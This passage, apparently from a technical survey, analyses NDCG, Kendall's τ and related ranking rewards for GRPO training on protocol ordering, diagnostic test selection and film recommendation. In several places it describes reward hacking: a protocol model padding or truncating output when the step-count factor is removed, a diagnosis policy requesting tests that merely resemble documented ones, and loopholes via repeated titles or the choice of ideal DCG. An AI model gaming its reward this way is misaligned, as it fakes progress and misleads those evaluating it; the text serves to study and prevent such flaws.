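Rankings of the same results often differ very little in NDCG. Consider a query with an ideal DCG of 4.762 and two rollouts. If the rollouts differ only in whether a passage of grade 1 is at rank 9 or rank 10, swapped with an irrelevant passage, their NDCG differs by 0.0025. If they differ only in whether a passage of grade 3 is at rank 1 or rank 10, again swapped with an irrelevant passage, the difference is 0.45, which is nearly 180 times as large and matters far more to anyone using the search engine. In both cases the better list gets an advantage of +1 and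 the worse list −1, because with two rollouts the advantage depends only on the sign of the difference.

The position discount therefore has less effect than its formula suggests. It still determines which list in a group scores higher and, in larger groups, by how much relative to the others. But when mistakes occur in different groups, it no longer makes those near the bottom of a list matter less than those at the top. As a policy improves and gets the top of most lists right, the lists in more of its groups will differ only near the bottom, and these differences are also the most likely to depend on a single doubtful grade.

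Right-or-wrong rewards limit this problem. With eight rollouts and at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes a query's weight by a factor of at most 1.5. Rewards with many possible values have no such minimum. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommendations, where the reward for an item is the share of people who named it. If one list in a group hits an item that 1 person in 40 named and the rest hit nothing, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. One training run with these fractional rewards went badly wrong after about 850 steps. But with a different model and a control on list length, training was stable, and dividing by each group's standard deviation gave better results than using a common scale.

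## Scoring a sequence of steps against a reference order

DCG needs a grade for each item. A reranker learns from grades that people gave to individual passages, but for many sequences the only label is an order that someone considers correct, such as the order of steps in a laboratory protocol or of tests in a published medical case. A designer can derive grades from each item's position in that order. In a list of five, the first item gets grade 5, the second gets 4 and the last gets 1.

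Such a grade indicates only which items come before others and no longer measures how useful each one is. The last step of a protocol gets the lowest grade even if the whole experiment depends on it.

### Grades from positions

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) use this definition of NDCG in *Personalized RewardBench*. Their benchmark tests reward models, which score a language model's answers, on whether their scores reflect what a particular user wants. To check whether the benchmark predicts anything useful, they ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy, then by the quality of the answers each one selected from 16 candidates. The second ranking is the reference. Its grades run from 6 for the best model to 1 for the worst, and exponential gain converts them to 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1.

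Ma and colleagues evaluated a benchmark by comparing two finished rankings of reward models. They did not train any model on the score, but their result shows that NDCG can be high when rank correlation is low. The benchmark put the best reward model first and the second-best last. The NDCG was 0.918, while Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, was only 0.257.

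The best model contributes 63 of the ideal DCG of 94.6. With that model in first place and the other five in random order, NDCG averages 0.944, so Ma and colleagues' benchmark ordered the other five slightly worse than chance would. A completely random order of all six averages 0.699, close to the 0.659 and 0.702 of the two rival benchmarks. Ma and colleagues read the high NDCG as evidence that their benchmark identifies top models, but on this evidence it identified only the best one. That may be enough for someone choosing a single reward model, but giving first place two thirds of the credit is harder to justify for a sequence of steps.

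### Five items, two kinds of gain

The example uses a reference sequence of five items with grades 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Output A keeps the first item in place and reverses the other four, so its grades are 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. Output B moves the first item to the end and keeps the rest in order, so its grades are 4, 3, 2, 1, 5. The upper rows show the credit at each rank with exponential gain, which turns grades 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 into gains of 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1.

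| Rank | Discount | Reference | Output A | Output B | Fully reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 31.00 | 31.00 | 15.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 9.46 | 0.63 | 4.42 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 1.29 | 3.01 | 0.43 | 6.46 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.39 | 5.80 | 11.99 | 11.99 |
| DCG, exponential gain | | 45.64 | 41.95 | 33.34 | 24.85 |
| NDCG, exponential gain | | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.730 | 0.544 |
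| DCG, linear gain | | 10.27 | 9.47 | 9.26 | 7.42 |
| NDCG, linear gain | | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.901 | 0.722 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Output A keeps the item worth 31 at full credit. The other four items are worth 26 in total, and reversing them lowers DCG by only 3.7 points. In output B, the first item drops from rank 1 to rank 5 and loses 61% of its credit, or 19.0 points. The other four items each move up one rank, which adds back 6.7 points. Output B's NDCG is 0.730, slightly below the average of 0.736 for a random shuffle of the five items.

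With linear gain, the first item has a gain of 5 instead of 31, and the other four have a combined gain of 10. Moving the first item to the end now lowers DCG by 3.1, but the other four each move up one place, which raises it by 2.1. Output B therefore scores 0.901, nearly as much as A.

Counting correctly ordered pairs reverses the ranking, putting output B above output A. Five items make ten pairs. In output A, only the four pairs that include the first item are in the right order. In output B, only the other six are.

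The fully reversed list puts every pair in the wrong order but still scores 0.544 with exponential gains or 0.722 with linear gains. No item contributes a negative amount, and the discount at rank 5 is 0.387, so with exponential gains the item that belongs first keeps 12 of its 31 points when placed last. Any ordering of the five items scores at least as much as the reversed list.

As Zhou and colleagues note, all gains that rise with the grade agree on the top-scoring list, which here is the reference itself. But most of the lists that a policy produces in training are imperfect. Suppose a GRPO group consists of the four lists in the table. Their advantages depend heavily on the score:

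| Output | Exponential gain | Linear gain | Share of pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference order | +1.14 | +1.12 | +1.39 |
| A | +0.68 | +0.35 | −0.28 |
| B | −0.39 | +0.15 | +0.28 |
| Fully reversed | −1.44 | −1.61 | −1.39 |

Training with exponential gain makes A more likely and B less likely, while training with pair counting does the opposite. The high floor cancels out when the advantages are computed, so the reversed list gets a strongly negative advantage in every column. Because of the floor, someone could still wrongly take an average reward of 0.7 to mean that most of the procedure is right.

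Longer sequences make the effect of exponential gain more extreme. Each extra step roughly doubles the gain of the first one, so the first step supplies about 65% of the ideal DCG however long the list is. In a ten-step sequence, the first three steps supply 94%. Swapping the first two steps lowers NDCG by 0.120, while reversing the last five lowers it by only 0.0015. With linear gain, the same two mistakes lower it by 0.012 and 0.011.

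### What published systems train on

No published system appears to use DCG with position-derived grades as its training reward. The closest ones use one or the other. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) trains on NDCG@10 with exponential gain, but takes its grades from relevance labels. It also adds a second reward for correctly ordering pairs of relevant and irrelevant documents, because NDCG@10 mostly reflects the order near the cutoff, while the pairs cover all the candidates.

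Other systems do train against a reference order, but with different formulas. The most common is Kendall's τ, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs in the wrong order. Output A scores −0.2 and output B scores 0.2 on this measure. *Ranking-aware Reinforcement Learning for Ordinal Ranking* (2026) rescales τ to between 0 and 1 and adds a reward for producing a list of the right length.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) comes closer to a positional grade with one of its rewards, the Borda reward. It assigns 5 points to the first of five places, 4 to the second and so on, and awards those points only if the right item is in that place. Output A scores 5 of the 15 available points. Output B scores 0 because every item is one or more places off. The reversed list scores 3 because its middle item has not moved. A policy could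 therefore learn to prefer a complete reversal to a list with one misplaced item.

In *RoboReason*, Anupam, Lal and colleagues (2026) used a reference-order reward to train small vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on three tasks with pictures from robot cameras. The tasks were to order objects from left to right, order objects from near to far, and put shuffled video frames in order of time. They tried an all-or-nothing reward and one based on Spearman's correlation before settling on Kendall's τ. Spearman's correlation would not have separated the two outputs in the example above, because both score zero.

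The table gives the share of test sets that Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, put in exactly the right order. Both kinds of training used 700 examples.

| Task | Before training | Trained to imitate the reference | GRPO with Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, 3 objects | 16.0% | 47.7% | 67.7% |
| Near to far, 3 objects | 15.7% | 36.0% | 66.0% |
| Order in time, 3 frames | 17.3% | 16.0% | 21.7% |
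| Left to right, 5 objects | 0.7% | 15.3% | 17.3% |
| Near to far, 5 objects | 0.7% | 10.3% | 16.3% |
| Order in time, 5 frames | 1.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

The starting model was guessing. A random answer is right 16.7% of the time for three items, which have six possible orders, and 0.8% of the time for five. If a policy guesses the order of five items at random and earns credit only for a perfect answer, all six rollouts in a group score zero 95% of the time, which gives GRPO no learning signal. A graded reward such as Kendall's τ is attractive because it has eleven possible values for five items, so six rollouts rarely all get the same score.

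The reward also worked with imperfect references. Computer-vision programs produced the left-to-right and near-to-far orders. A person checked the test set and found at least one object in the wrong place in 15.7% of the left-to-right references and 26.7% of the near-to-far ones. The training references came from the same programs, and nobody corrected them. Accuracy on the corrected near-to-far test still quadrupled for sets of three.

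A policy can fail to learn much even when the reference order is sound. GRPO did worst at putting frames in time order, although the reference for that task came from the recordings' timestamps. In a later experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 8,900 examples per task, imitation raised accuracy on time order from 18.0% to 50.7%, while GRPO reached only 22.7%. The model could evidently learn more from the examples than it did from its own scored attempts.

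### When one step depends on another

Objects in a picture do not depend on each other, so a list with most pairs in the right order is mostly right. Steps in a procedure can depend on each other, so a single swap can ruin the whole procedure. Suppose a test has five steps: collect the sample, label the tube, add the reagent, incubate, read the result. Labelling the tube before collecting the sample does no harm, but it lowers NDCG to 0.871 with exponential gain. Reading the result before incubating makes the test worthless, yet NDCG is 0.998. Linear gain also scores the worthless procedure higher, at 0.996 against 0.964 for the harmless swap.

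Different gains would not remove the problem, because no term in the DCG sum depends on whether another step came first. Zhou and colleagues propose fitting the gains and discounts to people's judgements of which of two rankings is better. Laboratory staff could judge pairs of flawed protocols in the same way, and the fitted weights might penalize late mistakes more, but the score would still be a sum over separate items. Pair counting has a similar limit, because it penalizes a harmless swap as much as one that ruins the procedure. To reward a procedure for working, the designer would have to record which steps depend on which.

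In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Thoth, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes biology protocols, and compared each output with a published protocol. Under their strict order rule, an output earns 1 if its actions match the reference, or if removing steps from one sequence produces the other, and 0 if any two steps have changed places. They also considered a softer rule, which divides the length of the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed, by the length of the reference.

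Their example is a four-step protocol: harvest the cells, lyse them (break them open), centrifuge, and quantify. The next table compares the two rules with NDCG, using position-derived grades and exponential gain. The last column gives Thoth's full reward as a share of its maximum, assuming the output has the right format and every detail of each step is correct.

| Output | NDCG | Longest common order | Strict order | Thoth's full reward |
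|---|---|---|---|---|
| harvest, lyse, centrifuge, quantify | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| harvest, lyse, quantify | 0.933 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.69 |
| harvest, centrifuge, lyse, quantify | 0.975 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.58 |
| quantify, centrifuge, lyse, harvest | 0.602 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.21 |

NDCG scores the swapped protocol higher than the one with a missing step, and the strict rule does the opposite. Which error is worse in a laboratory depends on what the centrifuge is for, so it can't be determined from the names of the actions alone. If the centrifuge clears debris from the broken cells, spinning the cells before breaking them leaves the debris in the sample, and so does skipping the spin.

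The single word "harvest" also passes the strict rule, because it is a correct sequence with steps removed. Thoth's reward prevents this with a factor for the number of steps, which is 1 for the right number and falls to 0 when the output is too short or too long. The full reward is this factor times the sum of the order score, worth 1, and a score for details such as materials and temperatures, worth up to 1.5. Because the two scores are added, the swapped protocol keeps more than half of its reward, even though Sun and colleagues say that a disordered sequence makes a protocol invalid. They chose addition to avoid punishing small errors too heavily and to keep training stable.

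They also trained versions of the model without some parts of the reward:

| Training reward | Exact order of actions | Right number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Without the order score | 12.8% | 33.3% |
| Without the step-count factor | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary text similarity only | 21.5% | 44.5% |

Removing the step-count factor hurt performance the most. The model then wrote protocols that were too long or incomplete, and it matched the reference order less often than the untrained base model did (11.2%). The strict order rule still applied, but it allows extra and missing steps. This is reward hacking through output length, which a reward based only on order cannot prevent.

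Even with the full reward, Thoth reproduced the exact sequence in only a quarter of cases. This was the highest score in the comparison, slightly ahead of the much larger ChatGPT-4o at 24.0%. The measures also compare text with text, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these measures do not capture dependencies between steps, so a higher score is weak evidence that a protocol would work in the lab.

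Despite these limits, scoring against a reference has advantages. A program can check a protocol's strict order in one pass through the two lists, whereas a language-model judge needs a model call for each of many thousands of rollouts. The reward gives partial credit long before the policy can produce a whole correct procedure. Anyone can also recompute the reward by hand and see which step lost points, which is seldom possible with a judge's verdict.

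### Valid routes that the reference leaves out

A reference sequence records one way to reach a goal. A step that is not in the reference has no grade, so it adds nothing to the score. Suppose the reference has five steps, and a valid alternative replaces the first three with two different steps before finishing with steps 4 and 5. With exponential gain, the alternative's NDCG is 0.042, while the reference in reverse order, which may not work at all, gets 0.544.

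Practitioners may order the same steps differently. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a language model put the shuffled steps of 345 business processes in order. The average Kendall's τ against the published order was 0.53, and the model reproduced the full sequence in 24% of cases. The study used these scores only for evaluation. If they were replaced by an all-or-nothing reward for training, the other 76% of cases would all receive the same score, whether the model's order was unworkable or just followed a different convention.

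The problem is especially clear in medical diagnosis, where two competent doctors may order different tests for the same patient. One may start with broad routine tests, while the other goes straight to a specific one. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in a simulator built from 2,896 published case reports. The model sees a patient's first symptoms, then orders one test per turn for up to eight turns, naming its current diagnosis each time. If the case report does not mention a test, the simulator returns "unavailable", even if the test was sensible.

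Hsu and colleagues gave a main reward of 1 for a correct final diagnosis and compared two ways of adding a reward for the tests. The first is Jaccard overlap, the number of tests that the model ordered and the report documents, divided by the number that appear in either. Unlike DCG, it ignores the sequence of the tests, but it depends on a reference in the same way. If a model has ordered three of six documented tests, its overlap is 0.50, and ordering one more reasonable test that the report lacks lowers it to 0.43. The test reward is capped at 0.4, so such losses don't change it when the overlap is high enough to stay at the cap.

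The second reward still requires a test to be in the report, but gives credit only if the model's leading diagnosis is no further from the true one after the test than before it. Distance is the number of links between two diseases in PrimeKG, a large graph of medical knowledge.

| Test reward | Accuracy, MedR-Bench | Accuracy, rare diseases | Tests followed by a better diagnosis | No change | Tests followed by a worse one |
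|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 | | | |
| Overlap | 0.75 | 0.73 | 34.7% | 50.1% | 15.2% |
| Tied to the diagnosis | 0.77 | 0.73 | 35.1% | 60.3% | 4.6% |

The clearest difference is in the last column, which gives the share of tests that came before a divergent update, meaning that the leading diagnosis moved away from the truth. The share was 15.2% with the overlap reward and 4.6% with the other. Some fall was expected because the second reward directly penalises such updates. The share of helpful tests barely changed, and almost all of the fall was matched by a rise in tests that left the diagnosis unchanged. The model may have learned to interpret results better, or to change its stated diagnosis less often, which also protects its credit. Accuracy differs by only 0.02 on one benchmark and not at all on the other, which is too little to tell these explanations apart.

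The first row supports using references, since rewarding simple overlap with an incomplete list of tests raised accuracy by 0.06 and 0.09 over rewarding the diagnosis alone. Overlap was less useful as a measure of skill. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, 0.81 and 0.82, but several weaker models matched the documented tests at least as well.

One fix is to give partial credit to tests that resemble a documented one. Hsu and colleagues tried this, using a program to measure the similarity of medical phrases. The policy learned to request tests whose descriptions were similar to those of the documented tests but which were used for different clinical questions, so the reward rose but the diagnoses did not improve.

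Another approach is to judge a procedure without a reference. *BioPRM* (2026) instructs a language model to find steps in a biology protocol that are inconsistent with the rest. Under its instructions, missing optional details are not errors in themselves, and a protocol for one part of an experiment need not describe the whole. Such a checker could accept a valid route that nobody had written down. Using it as a training reward, though, would again require a model call for every rollout, and the policy could learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

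## Recommending a list of films item by item

Unlike the steps of a laboratory protocol, the films that suit a request usually have no order, so the reference is only a set of titles. A film in the set gets grade 1 and any other film gets 0, so linear and exponential gain give the same result. Only the position discount makes it better to put a relevant film first than last.

In *Rank-GRPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) at the University of Virginia, Netflix and Cornell trained small language models to read a conversation about films and recommend 20 titles with their release years. Unlike a reranker, the model gets no candidates and has to recall the titles, so it can also repeat a film, invent one or stop too early. The team mainly wanted to work out how to divide the credit for a list among its films.

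### Data, supervised stage and reward

The data are about 400,000 Reddit conversations, with 383,013 for training, 9,421 for validation and 10,972 for testing. Zhu and colleagues describe the reference set as the films that got positive feedback from the user. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, which uses the same data, describes it more exactly. Each of the training examples, which come from only 72,233 requests, pairs a request with one person who replied, and the reference set is the films that person named. The label is therefore what one stranger suggested, and it doesn't show whether the person who asked later watched or liked the film.

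One request in the data asks for 3D films to watch on a virtual-reality headset and lists seven that the user has already seen in 3D. Before any training, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, returned only the same seven films. Its NDCG@20 over the whole test set was 0.0021. Reinforcement learning makes slow progress when a model starts out recommending so few relevant films, because there is little to reinforce.

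A supervised stage therefore came first. GPT-4o wrote recommendations for a quarter of the training conversations. Some of its films were missing from the catalogue of about 7,400 titles, so a program used the recommendations to score similar films in the catalogue. GPT-4o then rated the best candidates from −2 to 2, and a last step adjusted the scores toward the films that Reddit users name. The small models learned to imitate the resulting lists, and soon more than 99% of their titles came from the catalogue. When the team used reinforcement learning without this stage, the 0.5-billion-parameter model ended with an NDCG@20 of 0.043 instead of 0.108. The difference was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, which ended with 0.104 instead of 0.128.

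The reward in the second stage is based on DCG@20. A title scores 1, before the discount, if it is in the reference set and has not appeared earlier in the list. Every other title scores 0, including repeats and titles outside the catalogue. If the list stops before 20 films, the missing places score 0 and the token that ended the list gets a penalty of 0.1. Each film after the twentieth also gets a penalty of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues don't divide by the ideal DCG because it would cancel out of the advantages.

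A reward of 0 does little to discourage invented titles, because real films that the reply didn't mention also earn 0, and these make up almost all of the catalogue for any given conversation. During reinforcement learning, the share of recommended titles that were in the catalogue fell slowly with both plain GRPO and the team's own method, though more slowly with the team's method.

### Credit from rank k onward

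Plain GRPO gives the whole list one advantage, so a poor film at rank 20 gets the same reinforcement as excellent films at the top. Zhu and colleagues call this "non-causal" because the film at rank 20 can't have affected the films the model wrote before it. *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* (2025) makes a similar criticism of GRPO for lists of medicines.

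Their method, Rank-GRPO, gives each film its own credit. It compares the credit at rank k with the credit at rank k in the other lists of the group:

A(i, k) = (r(i, k) − mean of r at rank k) / standard deviation of r at rank k

Here r(i, k) is the credit for the film at rank k of list i. Zhu and colleagues tried two versions of it. The DCG-based version counts the discounted relevance from rank k to the end of the list:

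r(k) = Σ rel(j) / log2(j + 1), summed over ranks j = k to 20

The other version credits a film only for its own relevance, so r(k) = rel(k). For a list of five films in which the first and fourth are relevant, the credits are as follows.

| Rank | Relevant | Plain GRPO | DCG-based | Own relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.431 | 1.431 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 1.431 | 0.431 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 1.431 | 0.431 | 0 |
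| 4 | yes | 1.431 | 0.431 | 1 |
| 5 | no | 1.431 | 0 | 0 |

When credit is based on DCG, the irrelevant films at ranks 2 and 3 still get credit for the relevant film at rank 4, but the film at rank 5 no longer gets any.

### Earlier ranks add noise but no bias

The complaint about plain GRPO suggests that it teaches the policy to write bad endings after good beginnings. In a plain policy gradient it doesn't, at least on average. Call the score from the ranks before k the early score, E. When the policy chooses the film at rank k, E is already fixed. Its average effect on that choice, over all the films that the policy might write there, is

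E · Σ π(film) · ∇ log π(film) = E · Σ ∇π(film) = E · ∇1 = 0.

The score from earlier ranks gives the same weight to the update for every film that could be chosen at rank k. Because the films' probabilities must add up to 1, these updates cancel on average.

However, they cancel only on average. Of four example lists, two start with relevant films at ranks 1 and 2, and the other two have no relevant film in the first 19 places. In each pair, only one list has a relevant film at rank 20, which adds 0.228 to its DCG.

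| First 19 films | Film at rank 20 | DCG@20 | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two relevant | Relevant | 1.859 | +0.929 |
| Two relevant | Irrelevant | 1.631 | +0.702 |
| None relevant | Relevant | 0.228 | −0.702 |
| None relevant | Irrelevant | 0 | −0.929 |

Training reinforces the irrelevant last film in the second list and penalises the relevant one in the third, the problem Zhu and colleagues describe. On average, though, relevant last films get +0.114 and irrelevant ones −0.114, and the difference of 0.228 is what a relevant film at rank 20 adds to the reward. If the credit leaves out the earlier ranks, each relevant last film gets +0.114 and each irrelevant one −0.114 without any averaging. In this example, the first 19 films add noise about seven times as large as the signal.

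Unlike a plain policy gradient, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and by the length of the response, so the cancellation is not exact. Still, the main drawback of whole-list credit should be slower learning. Oosterhuis and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their rankers reached almost the same NDCG with whole-list credit as with placement credit once a baseline had removed most of the noise.

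Besides changing how credit is assigned, Rank-GRPO standardises advantages separately at each rank. In the four-list example, this raises the average advantage of a relevant last film from 0.14 under plain GRPO to 1. A film at rank 20 then affects training as strongly as one at rank 1, although it contributes less than a quarter as much to DCG. Rank-GRPO also averages over the tokens of each title, so a long title no longer counts for more than a short one. Comparing plain GRPO with the DCG-based version of Rank-GRPO therefore tests all three changes together.

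### Own relevance beats DCG on NDCG

The table gives NDCG@20 on the Reddit test set.

| Model | Supervised stage only | Plain GRPO | DCG-based credit | Own relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0704 | 0.0945 | 0.1017 | 0.1079 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0819 | 0.1097 | 0.1134 | 0.1153 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0842 | 0.1170 | 0.1239 | 0.1283 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.1197 without training. At every size, the version that credits each film only for its own relevance has the highest NDCG, ahead of the version derived from DCG.

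Zhu and colleagues put the standard errors of these scores between 0.0010 and 0.0025. The gap between the last two columns is 0.0062 for the smallest model and 0.0044 for the largest, but only 0.0019 for the middle one, which could easily be chance. The standard errors may also be too small. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the 10,972 test examples come from 2,050 requests, so a calculation that treats them as independent would overstate the precision.

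The three methods came out in the same order in all 13 comparisons that Zhu and colleagues made across both datasets, which is more convincing than any one gap between scores. They repeated the comparison using each batch of lists for two updates, and again on ReDial, a smaller set of conversations about films. On ReDial they also trained a model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 0.2095 with plain GRPO, 0.2245 with DCG-based credit and 0.2416 with own relevance.

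*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* separately tests whole-list credit with a newer 2-billion-parameter model. The supervised model found 15.4% of the reference films before reinforcement learning. After 2,000 training steps, GRPO with one reward per list found 18.5%, and Rank-GRPO, which rewarded each film for its own relevance, found 21.0%. The list reward was recall, which ignores order, so the two methods differed in their rewards as well as in how they assigned credit.

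### What the discount does during training

The two versions differ in whether a film gets credit for the films after it, so comparing them doesn't show that the position discount is harmful in training. Adding the discount to the own-relevance version would leave its advantages unchanged. Every list in the group has the same discount at a given rank, so it cancels out of the advantages just as the ideal DCG does.

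In the DCG-based version, the discount only determines how much those later films count. Multiplying its credit by log2(k + 1), which standardisation also cancels, gives

rel(k) + Σ rel(j) · log2(k + 1) / log2(j + 1), summed over ranks j = k + 1 to 20.

In the credit for the film at rank 1, a relevant film at rank 2 counts 0.63 and one at rank 20 counts 0.23. In the credit for the film at rank 10, a relevant film at rank 11 counts 0.96 and one at rank 20 counts 0.79. Halfway down the list, then, a film's credit is close to a plain count of the relevant films from that rank on.

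Later films are therefore another source of noise. If each film independently has the same small chance of being relevant, the relevance of the film at rank 10 accounts for about 3% of the variance in its credit under plain GRPO, 12% in the DCG-based version and all of it in the own-relevance version.

The choice at rank k can affect later films but not earlier ones, so leaving later films out of the credit for that choice could bias the gradient. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* confirms that own-relevance credit omits terms that belong in the gradient, even if the goal is only to raise the number of relevant films. This omission does little harm for a list of films. Let p be the probability that a film is in the reference set, given the conversation. The average DCG of a list is the sum of each film's p times the discount at its rank, and it is highest when the films are in descending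 order of p. A policy that always writes the most probable film it has not yet used produces this order. Own-relevance credit rewards that choice at each rank, so it teaches a good order without any discount.

The training curves show a similar pattern. With own-relevance credit, the relevance of films at ranks 15 and 20 rose and then fell, while relevance at the top ranks kept rising. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a system that retrieves good items and then reranks them. Once the policy has moved its best films to the top, weaker ones remain for the bottom.

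The argument for crediting each film only with its own relevance assumes that a film's value doesn't depend on the other films. In a procedure, an early step may earn no reward itself but make a later step possible, and this method would give it no credit for that. Any reasoning that a model writes before its list would also get no credit, because the reasoning has no relevance of its own.

In *FlexRec*, Pan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to Rank-GRPO. They argue that the credits at rank 3 are not comparable between lists, because a list that has already used the two best films has worse options left than one that hasn't. The options do differ, but this again adds noise rather than bias, because every film that could follow a given beginning has the same disadvantage.

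Pan and colleagues' own method, for reordering a fixed set of items, credits each item with the average NDCG the list would lose if that item swapped places with each item below it. Swapping the items at ranks k and j changes DCG by the difference between the items' grades times the difference between the ranks' discounts, so a mistake at the top counts for more than the same mistake at the bottom. Pan and colleagues keep this extra weight on the top ranks by standardising the credits of all ranks together, whereas Rank-GRPO removes it.

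### One reply as the answer key

Better credit assignment can't correct the labels. In the training data, an average of 5.3 people reply to each request, though half of the requests get replies from no more than two. Each person names 2.4 films on average, and 88% of the suggested titles come from just one person each. Rank-GRPO scores a list against one of these replies at a time, so a film recommended only in another reply gets no credit.

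*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* estimates that 85% of the variance in the advantages comes from which reply the training example happened to contain. It proposes scoring each list once against all the films anyone named, and sampling each request equally often. With the 2-billion-parameter model and 2,000 steps, these changes raised the share of reference films found from 21.0% to 22.5%, and NDCG@20 from 0.109 to 0.116. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the new method matched Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step results in 25% to 53% of the steps.

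Most of the new method's lead disappeared with longer training. When both methods were trained until neither improved, the new one was clearly ahead in two of seven pairs and about level in the other five. The choice of reply had mainly slowed learning, much as irrelevant credit from earlier ranks does.

Many good answers appear in none of the replies. In the same study, two language models judged whether each title in the trained models' lists fitted the request, without seeing the replies. GPT-5.6 accepted 67% of the titles and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 58%. An average reply names only two or three films, so at most that many of the 20 titles could have earned credit from it.

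*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) describes the consequences for recommenders trained on records of what users chose next. A user might plausibly choose any of several items next, but the log contains only one, so GRPO often penalises acceptable recommendations. Because all users share one catalogue, pushing an item down for one user can also push it down for others who would have chosen it. The damage falls on items outside the sampled lists, which GRPO's usual constraint on drifting from the starting model does not cover. This matters most when a later stage uses the top thousand items and not only the first few. The paper proposes adding a term to the training objective that preserves the supervised model's order for a few items outside each sampled list.

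### Repeated titles and list length

A search engine normally returns each document once, so DCG needs no rule about repeats when it scores search results. But a language model can write the same title 20 times. If every copy of one relevant film earned credit, DCG@20 would be 7.04, compared with 1 for naming the film once at the top. With 13 films in the reference set, the repeated list would have an NDCG of 1.31, higher than the 1 that a perfect list gets.

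Small models sometimes repeat titles. For the request about 3D films, the untrained 1-billion-parameter model wrote seven titles and then filled ranks 8 to 20 with *The Prestige*, already listed at rank 4. The reply used for scoring did not name that film, and the list scored zero. If the reply had named it, the list would have scored 0.43 without counting repeats and 3.83 with them.

Counting only the first copy of a film closes this loophole if the program recognises copies. Suppose it accepts a title as relevant when the year is off by one, but detects repeats by comparing exact text. A policy could then earn credit twice for the same film by listing it under two different years.

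A DCG reward needs a cutoff or a length penalty, because otherwise extra titles can raise the score but never lower it, and lists tend to grow. When Zhu and colleagues removed the penalties for short and overlong lists, the smallest model found noticeably fewer reference films on ReDial. The size of the penalty mattered much less, and values from 0.01 to 1 gave broadly similar results.

The penalties don't guarantee the right length, though. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* tested the 3-billion model that Zhu and colleagues released and found that only 48% of its lists had exactly 20 titles, possibly because Rank-GRPO adds the penalty of 0.1 after standardising the advantages. When only one of eight lists has a relevant film at some rank, that film's advantage is about 2.5, so a penalty of 0.1 barely changes it.

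### Which items the ideal includes

If the ideal DCG is computed from the returned list, a single relevant film on its own scores 1, the same loophole as for a reranker that leaves out passages. For example, say the reference set has three films, and one list has relevant films at ranks 1 and 3 while another has only the first of them. If the ideal DCG is computed from the reference set, the lists score 0.70 and 0.47. If it is computed from the returned films, they score 0.92 and 1, so the policy would lose reward for finding the second relevant film.

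Zhu and colleagues train without an ideal DCG but need one to report NDCG, and their published examples show which kind they use. The reply to the request about 3D films named 13 titles. After the supervised stage, the 1-billion-parameter model's list included three of them, at ranks 1, 3 and 7. After reinforcement learning, it included five, at ranks 1, 2, 5, 13 and 17.

| List | DCG@20 | NDCG, ideal from all 13 films | NDCG, ideal from the returned films |
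|---|---|---|---|
| After the supervised stage, 3 relevant | 1.833 | 0.342 | 0.860 |
| After reinforcement learning, 5 relevant | 2.520 | 0.471 | 0.855 |

The reported scores of 0.342 and 0.471 imply that the ideal DCG comes from the full reference set. With the other kind of ideal, the list with five relevant films would have scored slightly lower than the list with three.

Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, do compute the ideal from the returned results. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to send each search query to one or more of 11 specialised search agents. For evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results from 0 to 3, and the ideal was the same results sorted from highest grade to lowest. If a search returned fewer than ten results, the calculation covered only those. A single result of grade 1 therefore scores 1, while three results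 with grades 2, 3 and 3, in that order, score 0.92. A search with no relevant results scores 0.

Kondapalli and colleagues trained with a different reward, based partly on a language model's judgement of the content, so training did not push their policy to exploit the metric. But the choice of ideal still affects what their comparison means. Their router averaged 0.771, against 0.594 for Amazon's Nova Lite model. The spread they report for Nova Lite, 0.491, is about the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so nearly all of its queries must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. The metric seems to have mostly measured whether a search found anything relevant. Avoiding failed searches is a benefit, but these scores are a poor measure of how good the results were when a search succeeded. The judge had graded the results of all the systems together, so an ideal based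 on that shared pool would have needed no further grading.

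## Ranked lists of possible diagnoses

A list of possible diagnoses, which doctors call a differential diagnosis, has no fixed length, unlike the lists of exactly 20 films that Zhu and colleagues asked their models for. It may have one entry when a case is clear and ten when it isn't. The reward therefore influences how many conditions a language model names, as well as which ones and in what order.

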